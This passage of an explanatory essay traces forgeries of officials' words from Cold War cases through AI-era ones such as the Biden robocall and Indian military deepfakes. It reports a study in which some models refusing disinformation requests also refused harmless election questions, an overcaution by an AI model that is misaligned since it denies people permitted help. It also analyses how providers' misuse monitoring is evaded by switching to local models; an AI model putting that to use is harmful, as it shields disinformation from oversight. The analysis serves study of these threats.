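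The fullest case for authenticity appears in CovertAction Magazine, a left-wing American publication whose predecessor printed the manual in January 1979. It rests mainly on three pieces of evidence. In 1981 Italian police found a copy in the luggage of Licio Gelli's daughter. Gelli, who headed the illegal Masonic lodge P2, later said a friend in the CIA had given it to him. Ray Cline, a former CIA deputy director, told the BBC he suspected the document was authentic. In 2018 General Pasquale Notarnicola, a former counterterrorism chief of Italian military intelligence, testified that his service's archive had held a copy received from the Americans, and that it lacked the mark the service put on doubtful papers.

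None of this evidence establishes where the text came from. By 1981 the manual had been in print in many countries, so possession of a copy proves little, and the magazine calls Gelli a manipulator. Cline offered only a suspicion, and although Notarnicola's evidence is the best of the three, a missing mark shows that Italian clerks had not questioned the paper, not who wrote it. Italian courts have convicted right-wing extremists of bombings that the magazine links to American intelligence, but those findings don't depend on the manual.

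Most historians of intelligence agree with the American government that the manual is a forgery. Rid attributes it to Soviet intelligence, and Peer Henrik Hansen's review of Ganser's book criticised the book for not calling the manual a hoax. Another sign of forgery is the manual's secrecy stamp, which no genuine field manual bears. But the KGB's archives remain closed, and a Belgian parliamentary inquiry in 1991 could not reach a certain conclusion. If the manual were genuine, the list above would lose its most famous example, but the success rate would barely change, at eight of 14 known outcomes (57%).

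### Three forgeries with large stakes

#### The Zinoviev letter, 1924

Britain's first Labour government had already lost a vote of confidence when the Daily Mail published a letter on 25 October 1924, four days before the election. In it, Grigory Zinoviev, head of the Communist International, supposedly scolded British communists for their lack of revolutionary fervour. The Mail, which sold nearly two million copies a day, called it a civil war plot by the "Socialists' Masters". According to PoliticsHome, its editor had, unusually, shared his copy with rival papers the day before. Zinoviev and the Soviet representative in London both denied it at once.

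Gill Bennett, a former chief historian of the Foreign Office who led an official inquiry into the Zinoviev letter in the 1990s, concludes in Engelsberg Ideas' *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter* that it did not cause Labour's election defeat, though many Labour supporters have blamed it. Labour gained about a million votes compared with the previous election. The Conservatives had split over free trade in 1923 but had since reunited, and they would have won anyway. Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour prime minister, did not blame the letter for the result either.

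The letter still embarrassed MacDonald's party, and Conservatives used it effectively on middle-class voters, according to British Online Archives' *The substance of the "Zinoviev Letter" . . . was a gross forgery*. Nobody has proved who wrote it or ever seen an original. It reached London through the Riga station of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, where some officers may have known it was false and kept quiet, as The Spectator's *The Zinoviev Letter* reports. The service thus both delivered the letter and vouched for it. The letter rates a 2 because many readers surely believed it, but the evidence that it changed the election result is poor.

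#### The Niger uranium papers, 2002–2003

In October 2002 an Italian who sold information offered a journalist at the magazine Panorama papers in which Niger agreed to sell Iraq 500 tonnes of uranium a year. Panorama did not publish them. The journalist took copies to the American embassy in Rome, and they went on to Washington, where an analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau soon suspected they were fake. President George W. Bush nevertheless told Congress in his January 2003 State of the Union address that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

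The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had been asking for the evidence since December and received the papers in early February. Its staff checked the names and dates with ordinary internet searches. One letter, dated October 2000, bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. Another cited a constitution that Niger had since replaced. The inspectors also compared the form, signatures and contents with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. On 7 March, 13 days before the invasion of Iraq began, the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "in fact not authentic".

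How much the papers mattered is still disputed. Italian intelligence had sent Washington reports of a uranium deal in 2001 and 2002, apparently based on the same text, so the forgery was influencing analysts before anyone outside Italy had seen the pages. The British government said its own claim rested on other intelligence, and Lord Butler's official review of 2004 accepted that the British did not have the forged papers when they made their assessment. The papers rate a 2 because some American officials believed in the deal. They don't rate a 3 because nobody has shown that an administration already preparing for war would have decided differently without them.

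#### The emir of Qatar's remarks, 2017

Shortly after midnight on 24 May 2017, the website of the state-run Qatar News Agency published remarks that the emir, Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, had supposedly made at a military graduation ceremony. In them, he called Iran an Islamic power, spoke warmly of Hamas, and doubted that President Trump would last long in office. Trump had met Gulf rulers in Riyadh days earlier to rally them against Iran. Qatar said within hours that hackers had broken into the agency and that the emir had not made the remarks.

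Saudi and Emirati channels kept reporting the remarks as real. Twelve days after the hack, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar and closed their borders, airspace or ports to it. The blockade lasted until January 2021.

On that sequence the forgery looks like the clearest 3 before AI, but the evidence securely supports only a 1, for two reasons. First, the four governments had older grievances, chiefly Qatar's support for Islamist movements and its broadcaster Al Jazeera, and three of them had withdrawn their ambassadors for most of 2014. Second, the Washington Post reported in July 2017 that, according to American intelligence officials, the Emirates had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied. If the officials were right, one of the blockading governments knew the remarks were false and used them as a pretext, much as Moscow may have used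 the Macron–Burnham transcript.

### Secondary Infektion

A Russian operation that began in 2014 suggests that posting many forgeries is not enough to get them in front of people. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020), a study by the network-analysis firm Graphika, traced at least 2,500 pieces of content to the operation up to 2020, in seven languages and on more than 300 platforms. That is more than one a day for six years. The operation aimed to set Western countries against one another, and its most frequent target was Ukraine. By April 2020 Graphika had found some 250 images planted in the operation's articles, nearly all of them suspected forgeries, according to the passage of the study that TechYes quotes. That is about 40 a year, compared with the six to eight Soviet forgeries a year that American officials were detecting in the late 1970s.

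Dolidze (2021) reports in *2,500 Posts, 300 Platforms, 6 Years* that posts from the Secondary Infektion operation often got little attention online. EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project on Russian disinformation, concluded in *Secondary Infektion* that the operators had put huge resources into forging letters, blog posts and articles without achieving anything.

A likely reason the forgeries reached so few people is the way the operators hid their identity. Most posts came from accounts that the operators opened, used once and abandoned, according to Courthouse News. This hid them very well, and in 2020 Graphika still could not say which organisation was responsible. But a new account has no followers or reputation, so each forgery started without an audience. Cold War forgers avoided this problem by reaching an existing audience, usually that of a newspaper.

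The operation's best-known result came from genuine documents. In 2019 it used anonymous accounts to leak papers on trade talks between Britain and the United States. The papers drew little notice until late November, when the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, held them up at a press conference during the general election campaign. He gave them the audience the accounts lacked, and they could survive scrutiny because they were real.

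### Why some worked

The quality of a forgery explains surprisingly little about whether it worked. The Mondale interview and the Carter speech were both poorly made, with errors that an educated American would not have made. No newspaper printed the Mondale interview, but two Athens papers printed the Carter speech, including the mainstream To Vima. Greeks had been angry with Washington since Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, and a speech belittling Greece fit what many of them already believed about the American president. In Naples, handbills were blaming an American base for the deaths of 80 infants before the forged letter from Captain Green, the American defence attaché, appeared. By denying the rumour, the letter brought the story into the national press under an official's name. Bittman's rule was that disinformation must "at least partially respond to reality, or at least accepted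 views."

Such beliefs can persist after a forgery is exposed. In 2002, 22 years after the House hearing, the Greek communist daily Rizospastis was still citing the field manual as proof that the US government had been behind the left-wing terrorism of the 1970s.

Timing made the difference for the field manual, which failed twice before Moro's murder and succeeded after it. Timing also made the difference for a forged letter of July 1958, in which an American bomber pilot in England threatened to drop an atomic bomb off the coast as a warning to the British public. Three weeks earlier, a mechanic at an American base in Britain had flown a bomber without permission and crashed it. The Soviet embassy in London gave the letter to the Foreign Office and the press, and newspapers throughout the West discussed it. The embassy released two more such letters six days later and another in September,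 but the press virtually ignored them. The forged letter from William Clark, then deputy secretary of state, hinted at a coup if the socialist Andreas Papandreou won the Greek election of 1981. The forgers were still trying to place it months after he had won and taken office undisturbed.

Good timing was not enough, however. Forgers nearly always tried for it, and the forged Mondale interview came out two months before the Camp David peace talks. The method of delivery better distinguishes the forgeries that worked from those that failed. Most of the 18 American examples arrived in anonymous envelopes, which left an editor to decide alone whether to trust a photocopy. The three forgeries with large stakes reached their audiences through a secret service, an allied intelligence report and a state news agency, which readers had some reason to trust. Secondary Infektion used throwaway accounts,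 which gave readers little reason to trust its forgeries.

Denials worked best before publication. In 1960 someone mailed Tokyo newspapers a forged embassy memorandum about hiding American U-2 spy planes on Okinawa, and the State Department countered it before any of them ran it. After publication, an interested party's denial rarely changed minds. Northrop's left the dispute unresolved, and Qatar's did not stop its neighbours' broadcasters from carrying the story. A clumsy denial could make things worse. When the Italian magazine L'Europeo was about to print the field manual, the American embassy in Rome wrote to the editor that publication would be "inopportune". He printed the letter with the manual, and people who believe the manual is genuine have cited that word ever since.

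The guidance sent to American embassies with the 1982 manual advised press officers to ask a journalist for time and say that the document did not "feel" right. They were to hold back most of the errors in it, because each one they revealed would help the next forger. That left the journalist with little to go on except the embassy's word.

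## What does an AI fake of an official cost to make and deliver?

The KGB took weeks or months to make a major forgery. Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, told NBC News that in January 2024 he made a fake recording of President Joe Biden in less than 20 minutes for $1, according to The Daily Beast's *Magician Says Dem Operative Hired Him to Make Fake Biden Robocall*. The $1 covered making the recording but not sending it to the thousands of New Hampshire voters who received it the next day.

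### How the software imitates a person

A language model is a program that has processed an enormous quantity of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Because that text includes the speeches and interviews of prominent officials, a model can often produce a passable imitation of a president without being given samples. For a less famous official, the user supplies samples, and the model copies the sentence length, the favourite words and the way a letter opens and closes. The forger still has to supply private knowledge, such as who calls whom "Joe".

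Voice cloning works in two stages. Developers first train a speech system on recordings of many people, and by comparing them the system learns which features of a sound come from the words and which from the speaker. Given a sample of a new voice, the system converts it into a set of numbers for features such as pitch, timbre and accent, then uses those numbers to read any text aloud in that voice. The expensive training happens once and works for every later voice. In the cost model, the developer has already paid most of the fixed cost F, and the forger pays a small fee. Cloned voices suit telephone calls because the line removes much of the detail that might reveal a fault.

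Lip-synced video usually starts from real footage. Software tracks the official's face and redraws the area around the mouth, frame by frame, to match a new soundtrack. The rest of the picture is genuine, including the lectern, the lighting and the official's hands. That saves the forger most of the work, but the gestures belong to a different speech, and anyone who finds the original footage can show where the video came from. Newer systems can generate the whole person from a photograph, or replace one face with another during a live video call.

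Officials are easy subjects for all three methods. They speak in public for hours at a time, into good microphones and in front of fixed cameras, and their governments post the recordings online, often with a transcript. They can't stop without giving up part of the job. But nearly all of this material shows how officials talk to the public. Much less of it shows how foreign ministers talk to each other in private, which an impersonator needs more.

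### The robocall before the New Hampshire primary

The best record of the Biden robocall, an automated call that played a recorded message, is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator. The FCC reconstructed the robocall from subpoenaed emails and an interview with the man responsible, Steve Kramer, a political consultant with decades of experience. At 8:57 on the morning of Saturday 20 January, three days before the primary, Kramer emailed Carpenter a script in which the president told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and stay at home on Tuesday. Kramer had written it himself, and had included "malarkey" because people associate the word with Biden. Carpenter sent back two finished recordings at 10:13. Kramer's father sent Carpenter $150.

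Kramer had more to arrange for the delivery. He hired a calling firm, asked for about 25,000 calls, and supplied a list of likely Democratic primary voters. He also chose the number that would appear on their phones. He wanted a New Hampshire number, because people there would be more likely to answer, and one connected with the campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. He found it in a public Federal Election Commission filing. It belonged to the household of a former state Democratic Party chair, who knew nothing about it. By 7:12 on Sunday evening the firm had placed 9,581 calls.

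The first puzzled voter phoned the former chair at about 6:17, minutes after the calls began. One recipient said President Biden had called her, and she asked to be taken off the list, so at least some recipients may have believed the voice was his. But three voters who later sued had all realised that the call wasn't from Biden and had voted anyway, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025).

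Kramer had assured Carpenter that a call with a false number could not be traced. An industry group that tracks illegal calls traced this one to Lingo Telecom, the company that had put it on the network. Lingo named its customer, whose records led to the calling firm and to Kramer. By 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the FCC had ordered Lingo to stop carrying such traffic. Carpenter went to the press on 23 February, and Kramer admitted his role three days later.

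The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, charging $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls its staff had verified and doubling the total because of the gravity of the case. The fine punished the false phone number and, as the law firm Cooley points out in *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024), did not depend on the AI voice. In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 charges of impersonating a candidate. According to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025), the defence argued that the primary was a straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, that the message never gave Biden's name, and that Biden had not declared himself a candidate there.

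The three voters did better in civil court, where Kramer failed to appear. In November 2025 a federal judge awarded them $7,500 each and banned him from doing it again nationwide. He told a reporter he would not pay them or the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

Kramer estimated that he spent about $500 in all (Ramer, 2024).

| Item | Amount | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Software for the recording | $1 | Carpenter |
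| Carpenter's fee | $150 | Kramer |
| Everything else, chiefly delivery | about $350 | Kramer |
| Fine for the false number | $6,000,000 | Kramer, who refuses to pay |
| Settlement with the FCC | $1,000,000 | Lingo Telecom |
| Damages to three voters | $22,500 | Kramer, who refuses to pay |

Each call cost Kramer about five cents. The recording cost $150, or 30% of his budget, and delivery took most of the rest, although he made little effort to cover his tracks. A human impersonator would probably have charged more for the recording, but hardly enough to stop the plan. AI let Kramer get a convincing imitation of Biden's voice by mid-morning, from a man who, according to Kramer, did not know what the recording was for.

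The fine is far larger than the cost of making and delivering the calls. Even with only a one in 100 chance of being caught and fined $6 million, a forger would face an expected loss of $60,000, or 120 times what Kramer spent, so the calls would have to be worth at least that much to the forger. But a fine deters only forgers who expect to have to pay it, and so far the company that carried the calls has agreed to pay far more than Kramer, who ordered them. The penalties would have been much the same for a human mimic, because the laws behind the fine and the damages cover false caller numbers, prerecorded calls without consent, and political calls that conceal their origin.

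Kramer says he wanted to warn people about AI, and he boasted that his $500 had bought $5 million worth of media coverage. If he did want to warn people, he needed the forgery to be exposed. The FCC rejected his explanation and found that he had intended to deprive people of their votes.

### What a language model saves

Musser's comparison between writing posts by hand and checking a language model's drafts comes down to one inequality. A worker who writes by hand costs *w/r* per post, where *w* is the hourly wage and *r* the number of posts written in an hour. A worker who checks a model's drafts gets through *a* times as many in an hour but can use only a share *p* of them, and each draft costs *i* in computing. The model saves money when

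(*w/ar* + *i*) / *p* < *w/r*

Computing costs so little compared with wages that *i* is almost negligible, which leaves roughly *a* > 1/*p*. If a worker has to read four drafts to find a usable one, checking a draft must be more than four times as fast as writing one.

Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, from press reports and job advertisements for Russian propaganda operations. Based on studies of programmers who use AI to write code, Musser assumed that checking a draft is 2 to 10 times faster than writing one. Musser then drew 10,000 random combinations. On average, a language model began to save money when about 25% of its drafts were usable, though in 95% of the draws this threshold fell between 12% and 51%. The largest saving was about 70%, for a highly reliable model. With 75% of drafts usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save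 about $3 million.

By the same inequality, a model helps less with a minister's letter. A forger has to check that the draft reads well, compare it with real letters, look up where the minister was on the date and decide whether the accusation is believable. If that takes half as long as writing the letter himself, *a* is 2, and more than half the drafts must be usable before the model saves him any time. Even then, he saves only a few hours on one letter.

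Musser also calculated how closely a provider must watch its users to deter misuse. If propagandists' only alternative were writing by hand, the provider of a model whose outputs are usable 75% of the time would need to catch about 4% of them to drive propagandists away. The threshold is lower when propagandists can download a free model, because nobody can monitor a model that runs on the forger's own computer. They will then use the monitored model only until being caught costs them more than its higher quality saves. If the monitored model is usable 75% of the time and the free one 70%, the middle values of Musser's ranges imply that a propagandist switches once the provider catches more than about one draft in 1,350. Musser estimated that monitoring could cost a ten-million-post campaign at most $740,000 when a free model is available. That maximum falls below $250,000 where the free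 model is 90% as good as the monitored one and both are usable more than half the time.

Monitoring is even less likely to catch someone forging a single letter. If a provider caught one request in 1,000 and the forger asked for 20 drafts, his chance of being caught would be about 2%. His greater risk is that investigators later find the provider's record of his requests, as they found Kramer's emails.

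Refusals by the models were not much of an obstacle. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) put 2,200 malicious requests to 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. Most of the models complied without any tricks, and the few that often refused also refused harmless questions about elections. Readers mistook the output of most models released since 2022 for human writing at least half the time. The models did worst on false voting information for particular places, which requires local detail.

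Williams and colleagues also compared prices. A Chinese writing service charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so ten a day would cost about $4,500 a month. The same number of articles cost 30 cents from one of the best models in the study, used through its provider, or $9 from a free model run on a rented machine. The $4,500 is 15,000 times the 30 cents, but that ratio exaggerates the saving because it leaves out the cost of having someone check the articles before they go out. If checking is ten times as fast as writing, which is Musser's most generous assumption, the checker's time alone would cost about $450 a month, a tenth of the service's price.

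These prices are for models from 2023 and 2024, and text has become cheaper since. That matters little to somebody who needs one letter, because the computing was already almost free. Cloning a voice cost Carpenter a dollar, so that price has little room to fall. Video needs more computing, because the software must generate every frame, and more checking, because viewers can study a face. But the people who put a false prime minister of Singapore on a video call were after millions of dollars, enough to justify a large video budget.

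Cheaper content seems to have brought more suppliers into the market. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues predicted this in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a report by Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory. They expected firms that sell propaganda to gain from automating it. In August 2025, the head of investigations at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for "a lot more firms" to offer such services, but he gave no prices (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

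Low cost has not always been enough to get a new tool used. Musser notes that faked images and video stayed a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, and suggests that ease of use matters more to propagandists than what a tool can do. Kramer's case fits that pattern. He wanted someone who could make the recording fast, and Carpenter made it on a website.

### What is still expensive

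Goldstein and colleagues list four things that a propagandist with a language model needs: somebody must have built the model, the propagandist must have access to it, he must be able to distribute what it writes, and the message must affect the people it reaches. The first two now cost a forger next to nothing. AI does much less for the other two, which depend on things that software doesn't produce:

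- Trusted accounts. An account with followers and a history takes years to build or has to be stolen. Kramer borrowed the trust in somebody else's telephone number, and the FCC fined him for exactly that.
- Private numbers. The one Kramer used was in a public filing, and lists of voters are a tool of his trade. A foreign minister's Signal account is in neither.
- Inside knowledge. "Malarkey" is enough for a voter who knows Biden from television. A colleague of many years expects the speaker to remember last week's conversation.
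- An audience. Kramer could rent one for an evening, but only for a recorded message that people could hang up on. A newspaper editor or a cabinet needs a reason to listen.
- Safety from attribution. Kramer's calls were cheap partly because he bought them from a company that kept records.

Concealment costs the most, and it explains why delivery prices vary so widely. Reaching a voter cost five cents with almost no concealment. To hide properly, Kramer would have needed a calling firm that didn't know him, an untraceable payment, a carrier beyond the reach of an American subpoena, and someone other than an acquaintance to make the recording. Most of the evidence against him came from the people he dealt with, and a better voice model would not have prevented that.

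States can spread these costs over many operations. *Full-Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, presents research on how well-resourced governments combine broadcasters, diplomats' social media accounts, state-run news sites and networks of invented people. A government that already has these channels can publish a forgery in one and repeat it in another at very little extra cost, while an amateur has to build channels from nothing each time or steal them.

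### A propaganda site before and after AI

AI has made at least one part of delivery cheaper. The evidence comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators planted more than a dozen invented stories there, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, and surrounded them with ordinary-looking news to make the site seem real. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly everything the site published before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023.

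The site made a good test because it changed its method almost overnight. Until 20 September 2023 its operators copied articles from other outlets word for word, often swapping the name of the source for their own. After that date they used a language model to rewrite the articles. The researchers could date the switch because the operators mistakenly published some of the model's notes, much as the KGB's translators had left British spellings behind. One article included the words "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model".

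Wack and colleagues compared 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, before and after the site switched to AI. Daily output was 2.4 times as high after the switch. They took their baseline from the busier part of the earlier period, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated AI's effect. Topics also became more varied, with the average on a standard measure of variety rising from 0.29 to 0.45. Articles about guns and crime became more common, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

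The articles' persuasiveness did not change. The researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 Americans. Articles from both periods moved readers towards their arguments. The older ones were very slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

The evidence comes from one site, with no similar site that kept the old method for comparison. The operators also changed their sources when they adopted AI, from a few fiercely partisan outlets to a mix of Fox News and Russian state media, which must explain part of the wider range. The persuasion test compares AI with copying, since the older articles were other people's work, and copying was already almost free. AI let the operators take a neutral report from a mainstream outlet, give it the slant they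 wanted and publish a text that no search engine would match to the original.

The results are more relevant to the cost of getting a forgery published than to the cost of making one. The rewritten news was background for the invented stories. The story that spread furthest, a claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, was one of the carefully made inventions. Tens of thousands of people shared it, including members of the US Congress. The wider network also passed stories through media in West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt. The KGB had needed a receptive newspaper, but DC Weekly's operators bought an off-the-shelf website template, invented the journalists and used software to fill the pages.

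That also made the outlet easy to replace. Within months of the exposure, several near-identical sites had appeared in the names of other American cities. By August 2025, according to Axios, a pro-Russian group was using AI to imitate real news organisations, including ABC and Politico, so it did not have to build a reputation of its own. That same month, Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) reported evidence of a propaganda campaign linked to the Chinese government and called its scale and precision unprecedented. Both cases show that other operators have adopted AI, but without a before-and-after comparison like the one for DC Weekly, we can't tell how much it has saved them.

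## Who forges officials' words now?

When a convincing recording of a president costs a dollar, people who could never have afforded to forge one should start doing so. The Cold War lists are a poor baseline for testing that claim, because American officials compiled them to document Soviet conduct and had little reason to look for other forgers. Private people were also forging, and at least once the State Department mistook their work for Soviet forgery.

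### The punk band's tape

In the spring of 1983, newspapers in Europe received a tape that sounded like a phone call between Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan during the previous year's Falklands War. On it, Reagan seemed to threaten to use nuclear weapons in Europe to show the Soviet Union who was boss, according to Dangerous Minds' *Anarcho Punk'd*.

Crass, an English anarchist punk band, made the tape. According to a member's account in Vice's *Penny Rambaud on How Crass Nearly Started*, the band believed that the navy had warned several ships of an Argentine attack because Prince Andrew was aboard one of them, but had not warned the destroyer Sheffield, which the Argentines sank. Thinking that only a fake call could make this public, they cut up recordings of Thatcher's and Reagan's speeches and joined the pieces into a conversation. Because the words came from speeches, they sounded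 unnatural in a telephone call. Thatcher's press secretary, Bernard Ingham, found Reagan's part "far too fluent and articulate for the man in ordinary animated conversation", as Star Tribune's *Declassified UK documents show punk band's fake Thatcher-Reagan recording* reports.

The newspapers ignored the tape, and Thatcher won the June election by a landslide, but the British government took more interest. Downing Street's file on the tape opens with a minute that Ingham wrote two weeks before the vote (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, *Forged recording of telephone conversation between Prime Minister and President Reagan*, 2014). According to Stout (2014), in *(W)Archives*, MI6, the foreign intelligence service, called the tape a "voice patch forgery" and doubted that it was Soviet. It suspected Argentine intelligence or a left-wing group in Britain. MI5, the domestic service, replied that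 it had no information pointing to any "subversive group or individual in this country".

The State Department said the tape was possibly the KGB's work and fitted "the pattern of fabrications circulated by the Soviet KGB". One of its officials told the Sunday Times that the use of forgeries pointed "unmistakably to the Russians", according to Music Feeds' *UK Punk Band Almost Caused A Cold War Incident*. The CIA thought the Soviets were unlikely to have made the tape but could not spare the resources to settle the matter, according to a Foreign Office briefing in HuffPost UK's *Thatcher, Reagan And The Falklands Prank Tape Which Almost Caused Diplomatic Meltdown*. The Observer named the band responsible in 1984.

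The State Department inferred the author from the method. Crass had mailed newspapers an anonymous tape with a covering letter that appealed to what journalists already suspected, and the KGB routinely used the same method. Some of the documents on the American lists may therefore have come from someone other than the KGB. Probably not many did, because forging a State Department telegram takes papers that a punk band would struggle to get, whereas anyone could record a speech off the television.

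Other private forgers worked for votes or money. In October 1880, a New York newspaper published a letter in which James Garfield, a congressman running for president, supposedly welcomed cheap Chinese labour. It was a partisan fake, and Garfield won anyway. The Niger uranium papers reached the press through a man who sold information. In 2015 and 2016, a gang posed as France's defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and asked wealthy people for secret contributions towards ransoms for hostages in the Middle East. On video calls, one member wore a silicone mask of the minister. The gang took more than €50 million, and in 2020 a Paris court sentenced their leader, Gilbert Chikli, to 11 years in prison.

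Activists, partisans and swindlers were all forging officials' words before AI. If cheaper fakes have brought in new forgers, the evidence has to be a rise in the number of forgers or a new kind of forger.

### India's generals on X

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May launched Operation Sindoor, a series of strikes that began a four-day conflict. Videos of Indian ministers and commanders saying things they never said then spread on X (formerly Twitter).

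*How AI-Driven Deepfakes Are Fueling Disinformation Against India On X* (Rebelo, Alphonso and Chowdhury, 2025), published by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, identifies a few accounts that were repeatedly the first to post the deepfakes, including @InsiderWB, @Baba_Thoka, @Hawkss_eye and @abubakarqassam. In one video, the army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, appeared to say the army would cut its non-Hindu soldiers by more than half by 2028. Others showed commanders admitting to tactical mistakes or conceding territory to China. When an Indian-built Tejas fighter crashed at the Dubai Air Show on 21 November, killing its pilot, a deepfake of the air force chief criticising the government for buying the aircraft was on X within hours.

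That speed is new. In 1958, the forged letter from an American bomber pilot appeared three weeks after the crash it exploited, which was quick for the period.

Most of the videos began as real footage. Of the 32 cases that Alam (2025) examined for the fact-checking site NewsMeter in *Pakistan-linked social media handles target Indian institutions with warfare propaganda in 2025*, 26 combined a genuine recording with a cloned voice and altered lip movements. India's commanders had once kept out of the public eye, but after the conflict they gave more interviews and speeches to reassure the public, which also gave forgers material to alter. Pamposh Raina, who heads a unit in India that analyses deepfakes, told BOOM that her team came to expect a doctored version whenever a service chief made a statement.

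The forgers made familiar mistakes. Some scripts contained Urdu words that an Indian general would be unlikely to use, and the cloned voices repeatedly mispronounced the name of Nitish Kumar, the chief minister of Bihar. Badges and name tags on the uniforms were blurred or warped. A language model could have caught the Urdu words, but the forgers either didn't use one to check or didn't care, since a fake that costs almost nothing to make doesn't have to go undetected for long.

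#### Who runs the accounts

BOOM wrote that it was "not clear who is behind this campaign", but several things point towards Pakistan. A feature X introduced in late 2025 to show where accounts are located placed many of them in Pakistan, including some with Indian flags and slogans on their profiles. The accounts that repeated the videos also praised the Pakistani army and the Pakistan Muslim League-Nawaz, the prime minister's party. They posted in sync, and some of the central accounts regularly deleted old posts.

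The location data is weaker than it looks, and X warns that it may be wrong. Of the 13 accounts Alam listed, only five showed Pakistan, while three showed the United States, three South Asia, one India, and one no known location. The locations shown for the two accounts that spread the most altered videos, @InsiderWB and @abubakarqassam, had changed from South Asia to the United States. Alam took this as a sign that they were using VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and noted that one of them still had a link to Pakistan's version of the App Store.

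Even a correct location wouldn't show who runs an account, because a Pakistani patriot acting alone, a paid troll farm and an army propaganda office would all appear in the same country. One account on Alam's list has the initials of Imran Khan's party, PTI, in its name, but the accounts repeating the videos supported PTI's main rival, so the 13 accounts probably don't all answer to the same people. X also pays some popular accounts a share of its advertising income, which gives a forger a reason to post even if no government asks. The coordination makes a lone hobbyist unlikely, but nobody has published evidence that anyone ordered the forgeries, paid for them or employed the forgers.

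#### India's response

India pressed X to withhold the accounts, which hides them only from users in India, and used the fact-checking account of its Press Information Bureau to denounce the fakes. X suspended some of the accounts. The videos continued despite these measures. Alphonso (2026), in *How Pro-Pak X Handles Used AI-Driven Deepfakes To Exploit CJP Protests*, found at least 20 more from the same network in July 2026, when students and others in Delhi were protesting over leaked examination papers under the name Cockroach Janta Party.

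These videos contradicted one another. In some, ministers threatened the protesters with arrest and job blacklists. In others, senior officers said soldiers had resigned over the police crackdown, or accused the students of working with outsiders. The education minister did resign, on 25 July, and a fake video then showed the defence minister blaming Pakistan for it. British forgers had also taken both sides of the quarrel over Nasser in 1967, but their forgeries took months of planning. The network on X could try every version and see which one spread.

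### What the counts measure

By December 2025, BOOM had published more than 30 fact-checks of synthetic media since the Pahalgam attack. Over the whole year, AI-generated material accounted for 219 of the site's 1,067 fact-checks, or 20.5%, up from 8.35% in 2024 (Chowdhury, 2026, *BOOM Annual Report 2025*). Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated content now makes up nearly a quarter of what the British charity checks.

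BOOM's percentage is the AI share of its own fact-checks, so it also depends on how many checks BOOM published. The 2024 share came from 108 AI checks, which implies a total of about 1,290. In 2025 the number of AI checks doubled while the total fell by about a sixth, so the share grew faster than the number. Had BOOM published as many checks in 2025 as in 2024, the AI share would have been 17%.

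Most of the 219 have nothing to do with officials' words. BOOM classed 78 as "AI slop", mass-produced filler such as a 120-foot snake or the footballer Lionel Messi at a Hindu festival. Another 45 concerned the deepfake campaign against prominent Indians, and 22 of those showed military leaders. The campaign made up 4% of BOOM's work in 2025, and the deepfakes of military leaders made up 2%.

The figures also do not measure how many fakes exist, how many people saw them or how many believed them. Fact-checkers usually choose items because they are spreading or because a reader has asked about them. They rarely see a voice message sent to one person. Adding NewsMeter's 120 AI cases for 2025 to BOOM's 219 would also count many videos twice.

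With those limits in mind, BOOM's numbers can be compared with the older ones and with two other recent counts. TechRadar's *New report claims Trump is the most deepfaked US politicans* describes 156 deepfake incidents targeting serving American officials over two years, 90 of them involving President Trump. The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) reports that a Brazilian fact-checking agency and a university found at least 40 AI-generated political videos and images that went viral between February and June 2026.

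| Forgeries | Average per year | What the compilers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet-bloc forgeries of US papers, 1976–81 | 6–8 | Documents that American officials detected |
| British black productions, 1951–75 | 14 | The forgers' own records, including invented groups |
| Secondary Infektion, 2014–20 | about 40 | Images in one operation's posts, nearly all suspected forgeries |
| Deepfakes of prominent Indians, 2025 (Chowdhury) | 45 | One site's fact-checks |
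| Deepfakes of serving US officials, 2024–26 (TechRadar) | 78 | Incidents in the press |
| AI political fakes in Brazil, 2026 (OECD) | 96, if the pace held | Viral items only |

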